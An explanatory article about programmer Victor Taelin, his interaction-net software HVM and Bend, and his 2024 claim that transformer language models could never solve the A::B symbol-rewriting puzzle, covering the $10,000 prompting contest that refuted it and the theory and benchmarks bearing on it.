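# Victor Taelin's claims about the reasoning limits of language models and his $10,000 A::B challenge

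## Background: Victor Taelin's programming languages and how language models answer

Victor Taelin is a programmer and the founder of Higher Order Company, a startup that makes HVM, an engine for running programs in parallel, and Bend, a programming language that runs on it. In April 2024 he wrote on X that GPTs would never solve a small symbol-rewriting puzzle called A::B. By "GPT" he meant any transformer language model, from any company. He offered $10,000 to anyone who could prompt a model to solve the puzzle, and within days he conceded that someone had done it.

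In A::B, neighbouring symbols either cancel or move past each other, depending on their kind. Interaction nets, the model of computation behind most of Taelin's software, follow the same pattern. He had spent years on them before he wrote the puzzle.

### From proof languages to Bend

Around 2015 Taelin, then a 21-year-old computer science student, went through dozens of programming languages looking for the one that would make him most productive. As he recounts in *Higher-Order Company* (2024), he settled on functional programming, a style in which programs are built from functions that pass results to one another rather than from instructions that change memory, but then found that it was slow. The theory behind functional languages, the lambda calculus, has a single basic operation, which replaces a variable in a function's body with an argument. On a real computer, this can mean copying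 large structures and renaming variables to avoid clashes. Taelin thought that such a fundamental operation should take little computation.

John Lamping had published an efficient way to do this in 1990. His algorithm turns the program into a graph, in which a substitution takes one small step and copying happens piece by piece, never more than necessary. It combines simple graph rules with an add-on, the oracle, which tracks the scope of variables so that every program gives the correct result. Taelin's main engineering decision was to leave out the oracle. He estimated its overhead at about tenfold. Other researchers had already identified a class of programs that run correctly without it, and after months of writing algorithms inside that class, he decided it was all he needed. The current engine also omits the oracle, and Taelin explains in his paper *HVM2* (2024) that the result can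 be wrong if a program copies a function that itself copies its argument. For example, one compact way of writing 2 to the power of 2 fails.

Taelin's first large project came out of a job at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain. He joined the team behind its Mist browser and was alarmed to see people entrust millions of dollars to buggy smart contracts, programs that nobody can change once they are on the blockchain. He lobbied until the foundation let him lead a team on a proof language, Formality, in which a programmer can state a property of a program and the computer can check a proof of it. In *Introducing Formality*, a talk at the foundation's Devcon 4 conference in 2018, Maia and Souza presented it as a massively parallel language for formal proofs and smart contracts (Victor Maia is Taelin). The repository of its successor, Higher Order Company's *Kind*,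 dates from July 2018. A year after the talk, at Devcon 5, Burnham's *Grantee Exposé Lightning Talk 1* compared Formality to Agda, an established proof language, and described its runtime as a combination of Lamping's algorithm and interaction combinators. The runtime disappointed Taelin because Haskell, the best-known purely functional language, was still much faster, and he dropped the problem for some years.

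He returned to it with a better memory layout, which cut the space for a function node from 256 bits to 128. The result was the first HVM, which Higher Order Company's *Higher-order Virtual Machine 2 (HVM2)* describes as a 2022 prototype. On one core, it ran at about 30% of the speed of GHC, the standard Haskell compiler, and on several cores it was sometimes faster than GHC. Taelin claimed in his announcement, *HVM*, that it already beat GHC "in many cases", but in 2024 he said the parallel part had major bugs that he could not fix.

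To pay for further work, Taelin considered academic grants, whose incentives he distrusted, and then his own blockchain, Kindelia, before he settled on an ordinary company. Investors agreed to put in $5 million after about a week of meetings, but one pulled out, leaving $4 million. By the summer of 2024, Higher Order Company had spent about 60% of that, much of it on hires who produced little. Taelin blamed this mostly on his and his friends' inexperience as managers. The company's stated goal is "building the inevitable massively parallel future of computers."

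This led to Higher Order Company's *Bend*, whose repository dates from August 2023. The Future of Coding newsletter covered the launch in May 2024, a month after the A::B challenge. Bend looks like Python, and its selling point is that the programmer writes no code for parallelism, such as threads or locks. The launch post got 13,000 likes, though Taelin had expected fewer than 100.

### Interaction nets

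The French mathematician Yves Lafont introduced interaction nets in 1990 and published a minimal version, interaction combinators, in 1997. He said in his announcement of the 1997 paper that a system "with only 3 symbols and 6 rules" is a universal model of parallel computation.

An interaction net is a graph of nodes and wires. Every node has one main port, and some also have auxiliary ports. Each wire joins exactly two ports. Two nodes form an active pair when a wire joins their main ports. Rules apply only to active pairs, and each rule replaces a pair without changing the rest of the net. A program runs by rewriting active pairs until there are none, and the graph left at the end is the answer.

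Lafont's three symbols are the constructor and the duplicator, which have two auxiliary ports each, and the eraser, which has none. In Taelin's notation, `(A B)` is a constructor with A and B on its auxiliary ports, `{A B}` is a duplicator, and `~` joins two main ports. When two nodes of the same kind meet, they cancel, and the things behind them connect directly:

```
(A B) ~ (C D)   becomes   A ~ C
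                          B ~ D
```

When a constructor meets a duplicator, they pass through each other:

```
(A B) ~ {C D}   becomes   {x y} ~ A
                          {z w} ~ B
                          (x z) ~ C
                          (y w) ~ D
```

The two nodes have become four. C and D are now each connected to their own copy of the constructor, and A and B are each connected to a duplicator that will copy them in turn. A net copies a large structure this way, one node at a time. When an eraser meets a constructor or duplicator, it deletes that node and leaves an eraser on each of the wires behind it. When two erasers meet, both vanish. Three kinds of node can pair up in six ways, so there are six rules.

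A function call shows how this computes. The function that returns its argument unchanged is the constructor `(x x)`, where the argument enters through one port and leaves through the other. A call to it with the number 5 is the constructor `(5 r)`, where r is the wire for the result. When the two are joined as `(x x) ~ (5 r)`, a single cancellation performs the substitution that bothered Taelin as a student. It gives `x ~ 5` and `x ~ r`, and because the two ends of x are one wire, r now leads to 5.

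Interaction nets appeal for parallel hardware because each node has only one main port. A node can therefore belong to only one active pair at a time, and rewriting one pair never takes a node away from another. Exactly one rule also applies to each pair, so the order of the rewrites affects neither the final result nor the total number of steps, a property Lafont called strong confluence. A machine with a thousand cores can therefore rewrite a thousand pairs at once. In an ordinary program, two threads that write to the same variable can produce different results depending on which writes first, and programmers work hard to prevent this.

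Threads still have to coordinate when two active pairs share a wire, because two threads then need to reconnect that wire at the same moment. HVM2 handles this with a shared table that a thread can update in one indivisible operation. The first thread to arrive leaves an entry, and the second finds it and completes the connection. Taelin works through three possible orders for a small example with the number 42 at one end of the wire. In each, the far end leads to 42, although in one it does so through a chain of intermediate links. The program also has to contain independent work. A computer can do both inner additions of (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) at once, but ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4 has to be done one step at a time on any hardware.

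Taelin draws a much larger conclusion from this than Lafont did. He holds that interaction combinators are "THE optimal model of computation" and that every language and processor could run faster if its designers worked from them. Lafont's theorem is about what the combinators can express and simulate, not how fast they run. Their speed on the chips people own has to be measured, and the results are mixed.

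### How fast it runs

Taelin's headline speed figures for HVM2 are in rewrites, or interactions, per second. On an Apple M3 Max laptop chip, HVM2 performs 400 million interactions per second with one thread and 5,200 million with 16 threads. This is a 13-fold speedup, close to the ideal of 16. On an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card with 32,768 threads, it reaches 74,000 million. That figure is harder to interpret because a single thread on a graphics card is far slower than one on a laptop processor. The figure is also a peak, from a program with a very regular tree shape. A sorting program on the same kind of card ran at 1,300 million interactions per second, and at 12,000 million after Taelin changed how threads share work.

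Within weeks of Bend's launch, a programmer who writes as EduardoRFS tested whether a Bend program would finish sooner in another language, which interactions per second do not measure. For *Bend vs Reality* (2024), EduardoRFS rewrote one of Bend's own demonstration programs, a sort, in OCaml, an older functional language. Bend took 0.58 seconds on the RTX 4090. A parallel OCaml version, written in about an hour, took 0.86 seconds on an M3 Max, and a literal translation with no parallelism took 2.89 seconds. EduardoRFS estimates that the graphics card draws at least 100 times the power of one M3 core. EduardoRFS also points out that the sort is unusually well suited to parallel hardware, so most real programs would gain less from Bend.

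This criticism seems fair, and Taelin acknowledged the weakness behind it. He estimated that HVM2 on a single core was about 5 times slower than GHC, and up to 100 times slower on programs with loops and arrays that change in place. A reader who posts as Athas on the Linux news site LWN raised a deeper doubt in *Comments on "Two new graph-based functional programming languages"* (2025). Athas argued that most programs spend their time waiting for memory, and that graphics cards are fast only when neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses. There is no reason to expect such reads when a graph's nodes are scattered through memory.

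The complaint that Bend was 5 times slower on a single core may now be out of date. By mid-2026 Taelin had a new compiler that translates Bend to C, and Backlist, in *Bend-to-C compiler refactor passes 1,016 generated programs*, reported that it ran a test suite about 6 times faster than GHC on one core. The suite consisted of machine-generated programs for catching compiler errors, so it is weak evidence about everyday software.

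### How a language model answers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. It handles text in units called model tokens. A model token is often part of a word, and a pair of characters such as #A may be one model token or two.

The model produces an answer one model token at a time. The network computes the probability P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) that each model token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the model tokens so far. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and appends it to the text. The procedure then repeats on the longer text, so an answer of a thousand model tokens takes a thousand rounds.

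Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from the positions before it, weighted according to the tokens involved. This mechanism, called attention, lets the model use a word at the beginning of a page directly when it processes a word at the end. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token, however hard the problem is. A calculation that needs more steps has to be spread over several tokens.

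A prompt is the text a user gives a model to tell it what to do. It can be a one-line question or many pages of rules and worked examples. The prompt changes only the text from which the network predicts, not the network itself, so anyone who wants a trained model to carry out an unfamiliar procedure has to convey it in the prompt.

A chain of thought is intermediate working that a model writes before its final answer. Each token of the working becomes input for the tokens after it, so the limit on steps per token matters much less. For example, a model that must give the product of two long numbers immediately has only one pass through its layers to compute each digit. If it writes down the partial products first, each step is small. Mistakes in the working also become input, so one wrong line in a long calculation can make everything after it wrong.

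The leading models of early 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, could write a chain of thought when a prompt asked for one, and often did so without being asked. They mostly followed the pattern of worked solutions in their training text and seldom went back to fix an error. A reasoning model is trained further with reinforcement learning. It attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. As a result, it writes much longer chains of thought, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts over if it fails. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, five months after Taelin posted his puzzle.

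## April 2024: the A::B puzzle and the claim that GPTs could never solve it

Taelin posted the puzzle on X in early April 2024 with the words "A simple puzzle GPTs will NEVER solve". The full text is preserved in *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold. Taelin wrote that most children could read the puzzle, learn the rules and solve it in a minute, while every existing AI failed. He took this as proof that GPTs have "0 reasoning capabilities outside of their training set" and would never develop new science. He suggested looking for new algorithms before spending trillions of dollars on training another GPT.

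One puzzle is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because a model could fail at it for reasons that have little to do with reasoning in general. The claim about training sets is also easy to refute. There are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, different rows of 20 puzzle tokens, so a model that solves random ones cannot have memorised them.

Taelin's post ended with a row of seven puzzle tokens, which many readers took for the whole challenge. *GPTs dumb* (mmasias, 2024) preserves a copy of the puzzle text from 5 April that includes this row. Taelin later replaced the row with a placeholder and apologised for the confusion. He soon conceded in *A::B Prompting Challenge*, the page where he set out the terms of his prize, that his original statement was "absolutely wrong", since GPTs could obviously solve rows that short.

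He kept the narrower claim that GPTs "will never be able to perform long symbolic manipulations", no matter how much anyone scales them, and so will never manage the long reasoning he thinks hard theorems require. He still expected AI to solve the puzzle eventually, and he exempted new architectures, especially ones that make the transformer less rigid. He also made a testable prediction that no GPT would ever tackle 20-token instances without running code.

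### The rules and a worked example

An instance of A::B is a row made from four puzzle tokens: A#, #A, B# and #B. Two neighbours react when their # signs face each other. Taelin's puzzle file, *GPTs dumb*, has four rules:

```
A# #A   →   (both vanish)
B# #B   →   (both vanish)
A# #B   →   #B A#
B# #A   →   #A B#
```

Equal letters cancel and different letters swap places, much as nodes do in an interaction net, except that nothing gets copied. The solver keeps rewriting until no # signs face each other. The row from the original post takes seven steps:

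```
start   A# B# B# #A B# #A #B
1       A# B# #A B# B# #A #B     B# and #A swap
2       A# #A B# B# B# #A #B     B# and #A swap
3       B# B# B# #A #B           A# and #A cancel
4       B# B# #A B# #B           B# and #A swap
5       B# #A B# B# #B           B# and #A swap
6       #A B# B# B# #B           B# and #A swap
7       #A B# B#                 B# and #B cancel
```

The starting row has two rewritable pairs. The solution above begins with the left one, but beginning with the right one would make no difference. A# and B# face right and can react only with the neighbour on their right, while #A and #B can react only with the neighbour on their left. No token can therefore belong to two rewritable pairs at once. As in an interaction net, this means that every complete solution of an instance has the same result and the same number of steps, so a solver can make a mistake in applying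 a rule but not in choosing which pair to rewrite.

The process also has to stop. Right-facing tokens move right, left-facing tokens move left, and once two have met they have either vanished or passed each other for good. So each right-facing token meets each left-facing token at most once. With r of one and l of the other, there can be at most r × l steps, and for a row of n puzzle tokens this product is largest when the two kinds are equally common:

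(n/2) × (n/2) = n²/4

Six copies of A# followed by six copies of #B reach the limit, because nothing cancels and every token has to pass all six tokens coming the other way. That takes 36 steps, and 20 puzzle tokens arranged the same way take 100. Taelin gives the same maximums. Typical instances take far fewer steps. He puts the average for 12 puzzle tokens at 6, which is about right, and the average for 20 works out at about 13.

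The puzzle can also be solved by a shortcut. Different letters pass through each other unchanged, so the A tokens cancel exactly as they would if the B tokens weren't there. A solver can treat A# as an opening bracket and #A as a closing bracket, strike out the matched pairs, and do the same for the Bs. The answer is the surviving left-facing tokens followed by the surviving right-facing ones, each group in its original order. In the example, the As leave #A and the Bs leave B# B#, which gives #A B# B# without any rewriting. This matters for Taelin's argument because a puzzle with such a shortcut doesn't strictly need a long chain of manipulations, even if his prompt asks for one.

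### What the architecture can compute

Taelin attributes the problem to "specific limitations" of the transformer without saying which ones. The best candidate is the fixed number of layers. Theorists study it by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates whose depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys this work and explains that the comparison suits transformers because every layer handles all positions in parallel, so a stack of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth.

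The relevant class is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using and, or and not gates, plus a gate that detects whether most of its inputs are 1. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) point out in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that this rules out some simple-looking tasks, provided that some widely believed conjectures about complexity hold. For example, such a transformer can't simulate every finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates a small memory) or always tell whether a path connects two nodes in a directed graph. Taelin's intuition is right about tasks like these if the model has to answer at once.

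A::B doesn't seem to be one of them. Four years before the post, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, proved that a transformer can recognise rows of mixed brackets in which each type balances separately. With the As and Bs read as two types of bracket, these are exactly the A::B instances that reduce to nothing. The construction is short. Each opening bracket gets the value +1 in a coordinate reserved for its type, and each closing bracket gets −1. Attention then averages these values with equal weight over everything up to position i, which yields

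(number of opening brackets − number of closing brackets) / i

for each type. The row is balanced if this number never goes below zero and ends at zero, and a further layer can check that. The proof covers a yes-or-no question, whereas Taelin wanted the final row. But finding the survivors takes only the same running counts and comparisons between them, all of which fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can do. The TC⁰ limit is therefore no obstacle to A::B, even for a model that writes no working.

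A chain of thought leaves even less room for an architectural barrier. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer's power depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write before answering. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the tokens add little power. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. In the proof, the transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes.

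Solving A::B by rewriting is well inside P. It takes at most n²/4 steps, and copying out the row after each one takes at most n puzzle tokens, so the working has at most n³/4 puzzle tokens. For n = 20 that is 2,000, or a few pages. The worst row of 100 could need 250,000, which is about the size of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) that Kolaitis and Sengupta use as an example. A person rewriting by hand would have the same problem, and the bracket shortcut avoids it.

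These theorems apply to idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text, attention that spreads evenly over some positions and ignores all others, and a slightly modified normalisation step. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, answered part of that worry using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google had already trained. They built a string-rewriting system that can imitate any computer program. It has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, compared with four rules in A::B. They then wrote a single prompt under which the model applied every rule correctly. The model always chose its most likely output, so it should give the same answer whenever the same rule comes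 up.

The experiment's setup made each step easy, though. The decoding procedure moved a two-symbol window along the string and appended the model's output to the end, so the model never had to find its place in a long row or copy the row without dropping a symbol. A::B contestants had to get the model to do all of that in a single answer. Still, Taelin claimed that the architecture makes the task intractable at any scale, and the proofs and this experiment together seem to refute that.

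### What a trained model does reliably

A weaker claim, that a model may have learned the rules and still make a mistake somewhere in a long solution, is much more plausible. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained small transformers on their bracket task. Every transformer scored 100% on rows of up to 50 symbols, the lengths in its training data. On rows of 101 to 150 symbols, transformers with one common type of position encoding scored 63.3%, and those with another scored 3.8%. A version with no position encoding reached 93%, and an older type of network, the LSTM, still scored 100%. The transformer architecture could express a solution for all these lengths, but training often produced one that failed on rows longer than those in the training data.

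For a model that writes out its steps, the usual worry is that errors compound. Suppose it performs each rewrite correctly with probability p, the steps are independent, and it never repairs a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ:

| Steps | Instance | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | average, 12 puzzle tokens | 94% | 99% |
| 13 | average, 20 puzzle tokens | 88% | 99% |
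| 36 | longest, 12 puzzle tokens | 70% | 96% |
| 100 | longest, 20 puzzle tokens | 37% | 90% |

Taelin doesn't make this calculation, but it is probably the best reason to expect GPTs to fail on long problems. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that language models of this kind were doomed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half. The result is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore makes the manageable task about ten times longer. So the formula supports the claim that GPTs could never solve the puzzle only if something also stops p from improving.

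Its assumptions are wrong in both directions. On Taelin's challenge page, a programmer who posts as mateon1 described trying a prompt on Mixtral, an open model, which kept rewriting pairs that no rule covers, such as A# A#, and swapping #A B#, where the # signs face away from each other. These look like repeated misreadings of the rules rather than independent slips, and a model that misreads a rule will also fail many short instances.

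To measure accuracy over many steps, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary in which each word stood for a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs entirely right when it had to answer without writing out its working. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models had the same weakness. If earlier errors make later ones more likely, accuracy over many steps falls faster than the formula predicts.

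Reasoning models didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In a separate test, models had to look up and add the numbers for many words in one turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, failed at more than six words, while GPT-5 with reasoning handled 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. Under the simple formula, that corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and a model with that error rate would solve the 100-step A::B instance 99% of the time. The error rate doesn't transfer directly, because looking up and adding numbers is a different task from rewriting a row, but the result shows that p can vary widely within the same broad architecture.

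Correcting errors improves the odds even more. If a model is right 99% of the time and three independent attempts vote on each step, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000, and 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time instead of 37%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built on this principle. The system gave each move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, to a separate model call, discarded suspicious-looking answers and took votes until one answer was far enough ahead. With 20 disks, it made just over a million moves without an error. Software outside the model split the task and counted the votes, so this isn't one GPT reasoning alone, but it shows that a transformer's errors don't have to accumulate.

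### Odd symbols and clever children

Some readers suspected that the puzzle was hard because of how models split text into tokens. A#, #A and the spaces between them are unusual strings, and a model may receive them in pieces that obscure which side the # is on. One commenter on the Manifold page replaced the four symbols with A, B, C and D, added some helpful instructions and tried GPT-4 again. It still got the answer wrong, but it made only one mistake, in the second step, and ended with one symbol too many. This suggests that tokenization may have contributed to the difficulty, but it was a single attempt that changed both the symbols and the instructions.

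Taelin's contest rules greatly weakened this objection, because they let a prompt contain anything, including instructions to rename the symbols. In *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, cschubiner replaced #A and #B with %A and %B, so that left-facing and right-facing tokens no longer shared a sign, and added a warning that A# B# is not a valid pair to rewrite. If awkward spelling were the whole problem, a change like this would be enough to fix it, so if it helped only a little, Taelin could fairly say that the difficulty lay elsewhere.

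Other readers doubted that children could solve the puzzle. Taelin replied that most 12-token instances need only about six swaps, which he considered far simpler than addition, and that schools teach long division in third grade. This seems right for the average instance, but he offered no test on children, and an instance that takes 36 steps is a lot to ask an eight-year-old to complete without a mistake. For 20-token instances, he compared the task to work done by dedicated adults. He wrote, without giving a source, that the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, an American effort that began in the 1930s, multiplied 20-digit numbers with a success rate above 99%. Each multiplication involves 400 products of single digits, so the figure implies fewer than one uncorrected error per 40,000 products. People are unlikely to reach that level without written working and checks.

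When readers objected that humans would make errors and fix them, Taelin told contestants to ask the AI to review its work too. That's a fair reply, but asking may not be enough. When Sinha and colleagues instructed models to verify their own answers, earlier mistakes still caused some new ones.

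## April 2024 and after: the $10,000 contest, its winner and later models on the puzzle

Taelin's $10,000 offer made an argument on X testable. To win, a contestant had to write a prompt that got an existing model to solve random 12-token instances of A::B at least 90% of the time. Someone wrote such a prompt in about two days.

### The rules

Under the rules on Taelin's challenge page, contestants could control the model only through its system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's message. The prompt could be up to 8,000 model tokens long and contain anything, including worked examples, code, whole papers, offers of money or threats against the model's friends. The user's message was a random instance of the puzzle. The model had to answer in a single call, with up to 32,000 model tokens for its working, and put the final row inside a pair of solution tags. A prompt won if the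 model got 45 out of 50 instances right.

The sample instance on the page shows what this involved:

```
A# B# #B A# A# #B #B A# A# #B A# A#
```

One pair of Bs cancels, and the three remaining #B tokens must move left past every A# in their way. This takes 12 steps, about twice the average for a row of this length.

Contestants could use any existing public transformer model. Taelin recommended Claude 3 Opus and two versions of GPT-4. He banned fine-tuning (further training on the puzzle), internet access and running code. The ban on code was essential because a program of a dozen lines solves every instance, so a model that wrote and ran one wouldn't have to carry out the steps itself. Some readers asked why he didn't connect GPTs to Wolfram Alpha, a service that computes answers to mathematical questions. He replied that this would only give them access to solutions humans had already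 designed, and wouldn't help with new problems.

One rule excluded proprietary models whose architecture was unclear, yet all the models Taelin recommended were proprietary, and Anthropic had published very little about how Opus was built. A less generous organiser could have used that rule to avoid paying.

The pass mark of 45 out of 50 was reasonably strict. A prompt that worked 80% of the time would reach it only about once in 20 tries, while one that worked 95% of the time would nearly always pass. Contestants could enter as often as they liked, which made a lucky pass somewhat more likely, but a prompt that worked 10% of the time would still have had virtually no chance.

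Taelin first took entries on X, then moved them to the challenge page and asked for a hash of each prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Contestants posted the hash before the 10 April deadline and the prompt afterwards, so nobody could copy a rival's prompt or improve their own after seeing the others.

### Did Taelin move the goalposts?

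Several readers had already solved the row of seven puzzle tokens in the original post, and some accused Taelin of moving the goalposts when the contest asked for 12. He answered that the row was only an example, and that there are only about 16,000 possible rows of seven, so a prompt could list all the answers. There are almost 17 million possible rows of 12. Even the list for rows of seven, though, would have been far over the contest's prompt limit.

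The readers had a point, because anyone who got a GPT to solve that row of seven had done what Taelin said no GPT would ever do. Taelin conceded this when he called his original statement "absolutely wrong". *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* records that he had told people to "just show them this prompt", and that the prompt ended with that row.

Random instances were still a much better test, since a model can get a single row right by chance or with a prompt written around that row. The new terms were easier in at least one respect, because contestants had thousands of tokens to teach the model a method, while the original prompt gave it four rules and one worked example.

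Taelin said he had chosen 12 puzzle tokens "to make a solution possible, in good faith", after seeing some interesting prompting techniques. Asked whether he was confident that nobody would win, he wrote "Actually not!" He added that a win wouldn't mean GPTs could solve the problem in general. That caution is hard to reconcile with his post from a few days earlier, which had said "NEVER" in capitals, but he expressed it before anyone won.

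### How the prompts worked

According to Smol AI's *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, an issue of a daily AI newsletter, the best models began with a success rate of about 10%, and contestants had passed 90% within 48 hours. A user called Bob, @futuristfrog on X, won with a prompt run on Claude 3 Opus.

Opus's weights did not change in those two days, yet it failed with the early prompts and succeeded with Bob's, so the early failures were mostly evidence about the prompts. It is generally hard to show that a model can't do something, because its failures may only mean that nobody has found a prompt that works.

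A good prompt for A::B has to prevent a few particular mistakes. A model may rewrite a pair that no rule covers, drop a symbol when it copies the row, or skip ahead to a plausible-looking answer. One remedy is to fix the format of the working so that each line does very little. The Mixtral prompt from mateon1, which appeared on the challenge page a few days after the contest, works this way. It asks the model to imitate a computer terminal running a Python program. In each round, the imaginary program picks a pair, splits the row into the part before it, the pair and the part after it, looks up the replacement and joins everything together again. No code runs. The program is only a precise way to describe the procedure, and a sample run shows the model what its output should look like. For a short row, working in this style looks like this:

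```
A# ( B# #A ) #B   →   A# #A B# #B
( A# #A ) B# #B   →   B# #B
( B# #B )         →   (nothing)
```

The brackets make the model select a pair before it rewrites anything. To finish the line, it only has to look the pair up in a table of four rules and do some copying, which attention is good at.

Solving the puzzle reliably took both a strong model and a careful prompt. Mixtral broke the rules even with this clear format, and mateon1, who was short of money, never tried it on a stronger model. Another contestant, choltha, spent a lot of effort on Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model than Opus. Sonnet solved some instances, but none of choltha's changes made it reliable.

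Some contestants also replaced the puzzle's awkward symbols. When ismellpillows did this with a March 2023 version of GPT-4, the model solved 11 of 12 instances. Choltha had tried a similar replacement on Sonnet without success. The odd spelling of #A and A# probably did make the puzzle harder, as some readers had suspected, but changing it wasn't enough to make a weaker model succeed.

### The $2,500 prize for the cheapest solution

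Taelin also offered $2,500 to whoever could solve the puzzle most cheaply. In this second contest, a prompt had to solve 10 of 12 instances of increasing difficulty. That's a looser standard than 45 out of 50, since a prompt that worked 80% of the time would pass more often than not. But the instances were harder than random ones, because they included as many long problems as short ones.

Choltha won with a prompt for Claude 3 Opus. By choltha's own account, the prompt was essentially the work of another contestant, aniemerg. The 12 instances cost $2.76, or 23 cents each. More than half of that paid for the prompt, about 9,000 model tokens, which Opus had to process again for every instance. The answers averaged about 1,270 model tokens.

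The entry from ismellpillows was cheaper, at $1.85 for all 12 instances. Its hash had been posted about five days earlier, before the deadline, but the test results were published after it, which Choltha argued was too late. In reply, ismellpillows quoted a rule that referred only to when a prompt was submitted. That seems to have been the better case, but ismellpillows didn't press it and congratulated the winner.

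This GPT-4 result matters more for Taelin's argument than its place in the contest suggests, because this version was already a year old and OpenAI had said publicly that GPT-4 was an ordinary transformer. Anthropic hadn't described Opus's design, so someone defending Taelin's original claim could have said that Opus might not be one.

IronChariot's failed prompt solved eight of 12 instances and got one wrong. On the other three, all among the hardest, the model reached its limit of 4,096 output tokens before finishing. The contest allowed 32,000, but many models of the time had much lower limits. Another contestant believed they had a working prompt for ChatGPT, but their first example was a row in which no # signs faced each other, so the correct answer was to leave it unchanged. When they tried a real problem, ChatGPT appeared to use its code interpreter, which the rules didn't allow.

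### What the win refuted

Bob's prompt disproved the claim in the headline of Taelin's post. It also seriously weakened the claim that GPTs cannot reason outside their training data, since Opus had to apply unfamiliar rules to random rows.

One reasonable objection to this is that much of the cleverness arguably came from the person instructing Opus. Taelin had said that a child could read the puzzle, work out what to do and solve it in a minute, but Opus got thousands of tokens of instruction from someone who had studied its mistakes. A trader on the Manifold page for *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* called the Opus solution "comically long and verbose" and doubted that even GPT-5 would manage with only the original text.

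That objection is about how much help a model needs, though, and Taelin's claim was about what the architecture can do. If the transformer's limits made the problem intractable at any scale, no prompt could have helped. Better training can also reduce the amount of help needed without changing the architecture.

Taelin fell back on the puzzle's length, calling 12 tokens "REALLY low". His prediction that no GPT would ever tackle 20-token instances without a code interpreter still stood.

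### The 20-token forecast

The forecast doesn't specify a success rate or what kind of prompt is allowed. If it means that no GPT will ever get a single 20-token instance right, it was bound to fail, because many random rows of that length need only a few steps. The natural reading is that GPTs will never pass a test like the contest's, which requires solving 90% of random instances.

Even on that reading, the forecast looked doubtful as soon as Bob won. Under the simple model of compounding errors, the contest's pass mark of 90% on 12-token instances corresponds to about 98.3% accuracy per step. At that accuracy, a model would solve roughly 80% of 20-token instances, and at about 99.2% it would solve 90% of them. This is a rough calculation, and longer rows are probably harder to copy without a slip. Still, Taelin's forecast had no time limit, and a slightly better model could be expected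 to pass the limit he had set.

The output limit was the more immediate problem in 2024. If a model writes out the whole row after every step, a 20-token instance needs several times as much working as a 12-token one, because it takes more steps and each row is longer. IronChariot's entry was already running out of space at 12. Companies had set this limit on their products, and reasoning models soon removed it.

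The Manifold market set stricter terms than Taelin's contest. It asked whether GPT-5 could consistently solve instances of at least 20 puzzle tokens, using the text of the original post with only the row changed. That ruled out specially written prompts as well as code. The market's creator would judge what counted as consistent. At one point, traders put the chance at 79%, so they evidently expected a model to manage without the long instructions that Opus had needed.

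*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes the puzzle in a collection of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. Its "ab" program generates random A::B rows with 10 tokens on the easy setting and 25 on the hard setting, where the longest possible instance takes 156 steps. The hard setting goes well past the length at which Taelin expected GPTs to fail forever. The models get no specially engineered prompt.

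OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged 63.5% across all the tasks at the hard settings, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59.5%. The best model without reasoning training, Llama 4 Maverick, averaged 41.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40.3%. The tasks also include mazes, Rubik's cubes and Sudoku, so these averages don't show how well a model does on A::B in particular. The gap is still relevant to Taelin's argument, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are also transformers, which makes them GPTs in his sense, and their lead comes from their training.

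Some results support Taelin's side. On algorithmic tasks, the group that includes A::B, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 25.6% between the easy and hard settings, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 27.9%. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that current models have "shallow competencies" and may be applying templates from their training when they seem to reason. That may be right, but small, steady errors would also produce a fall of this kind.

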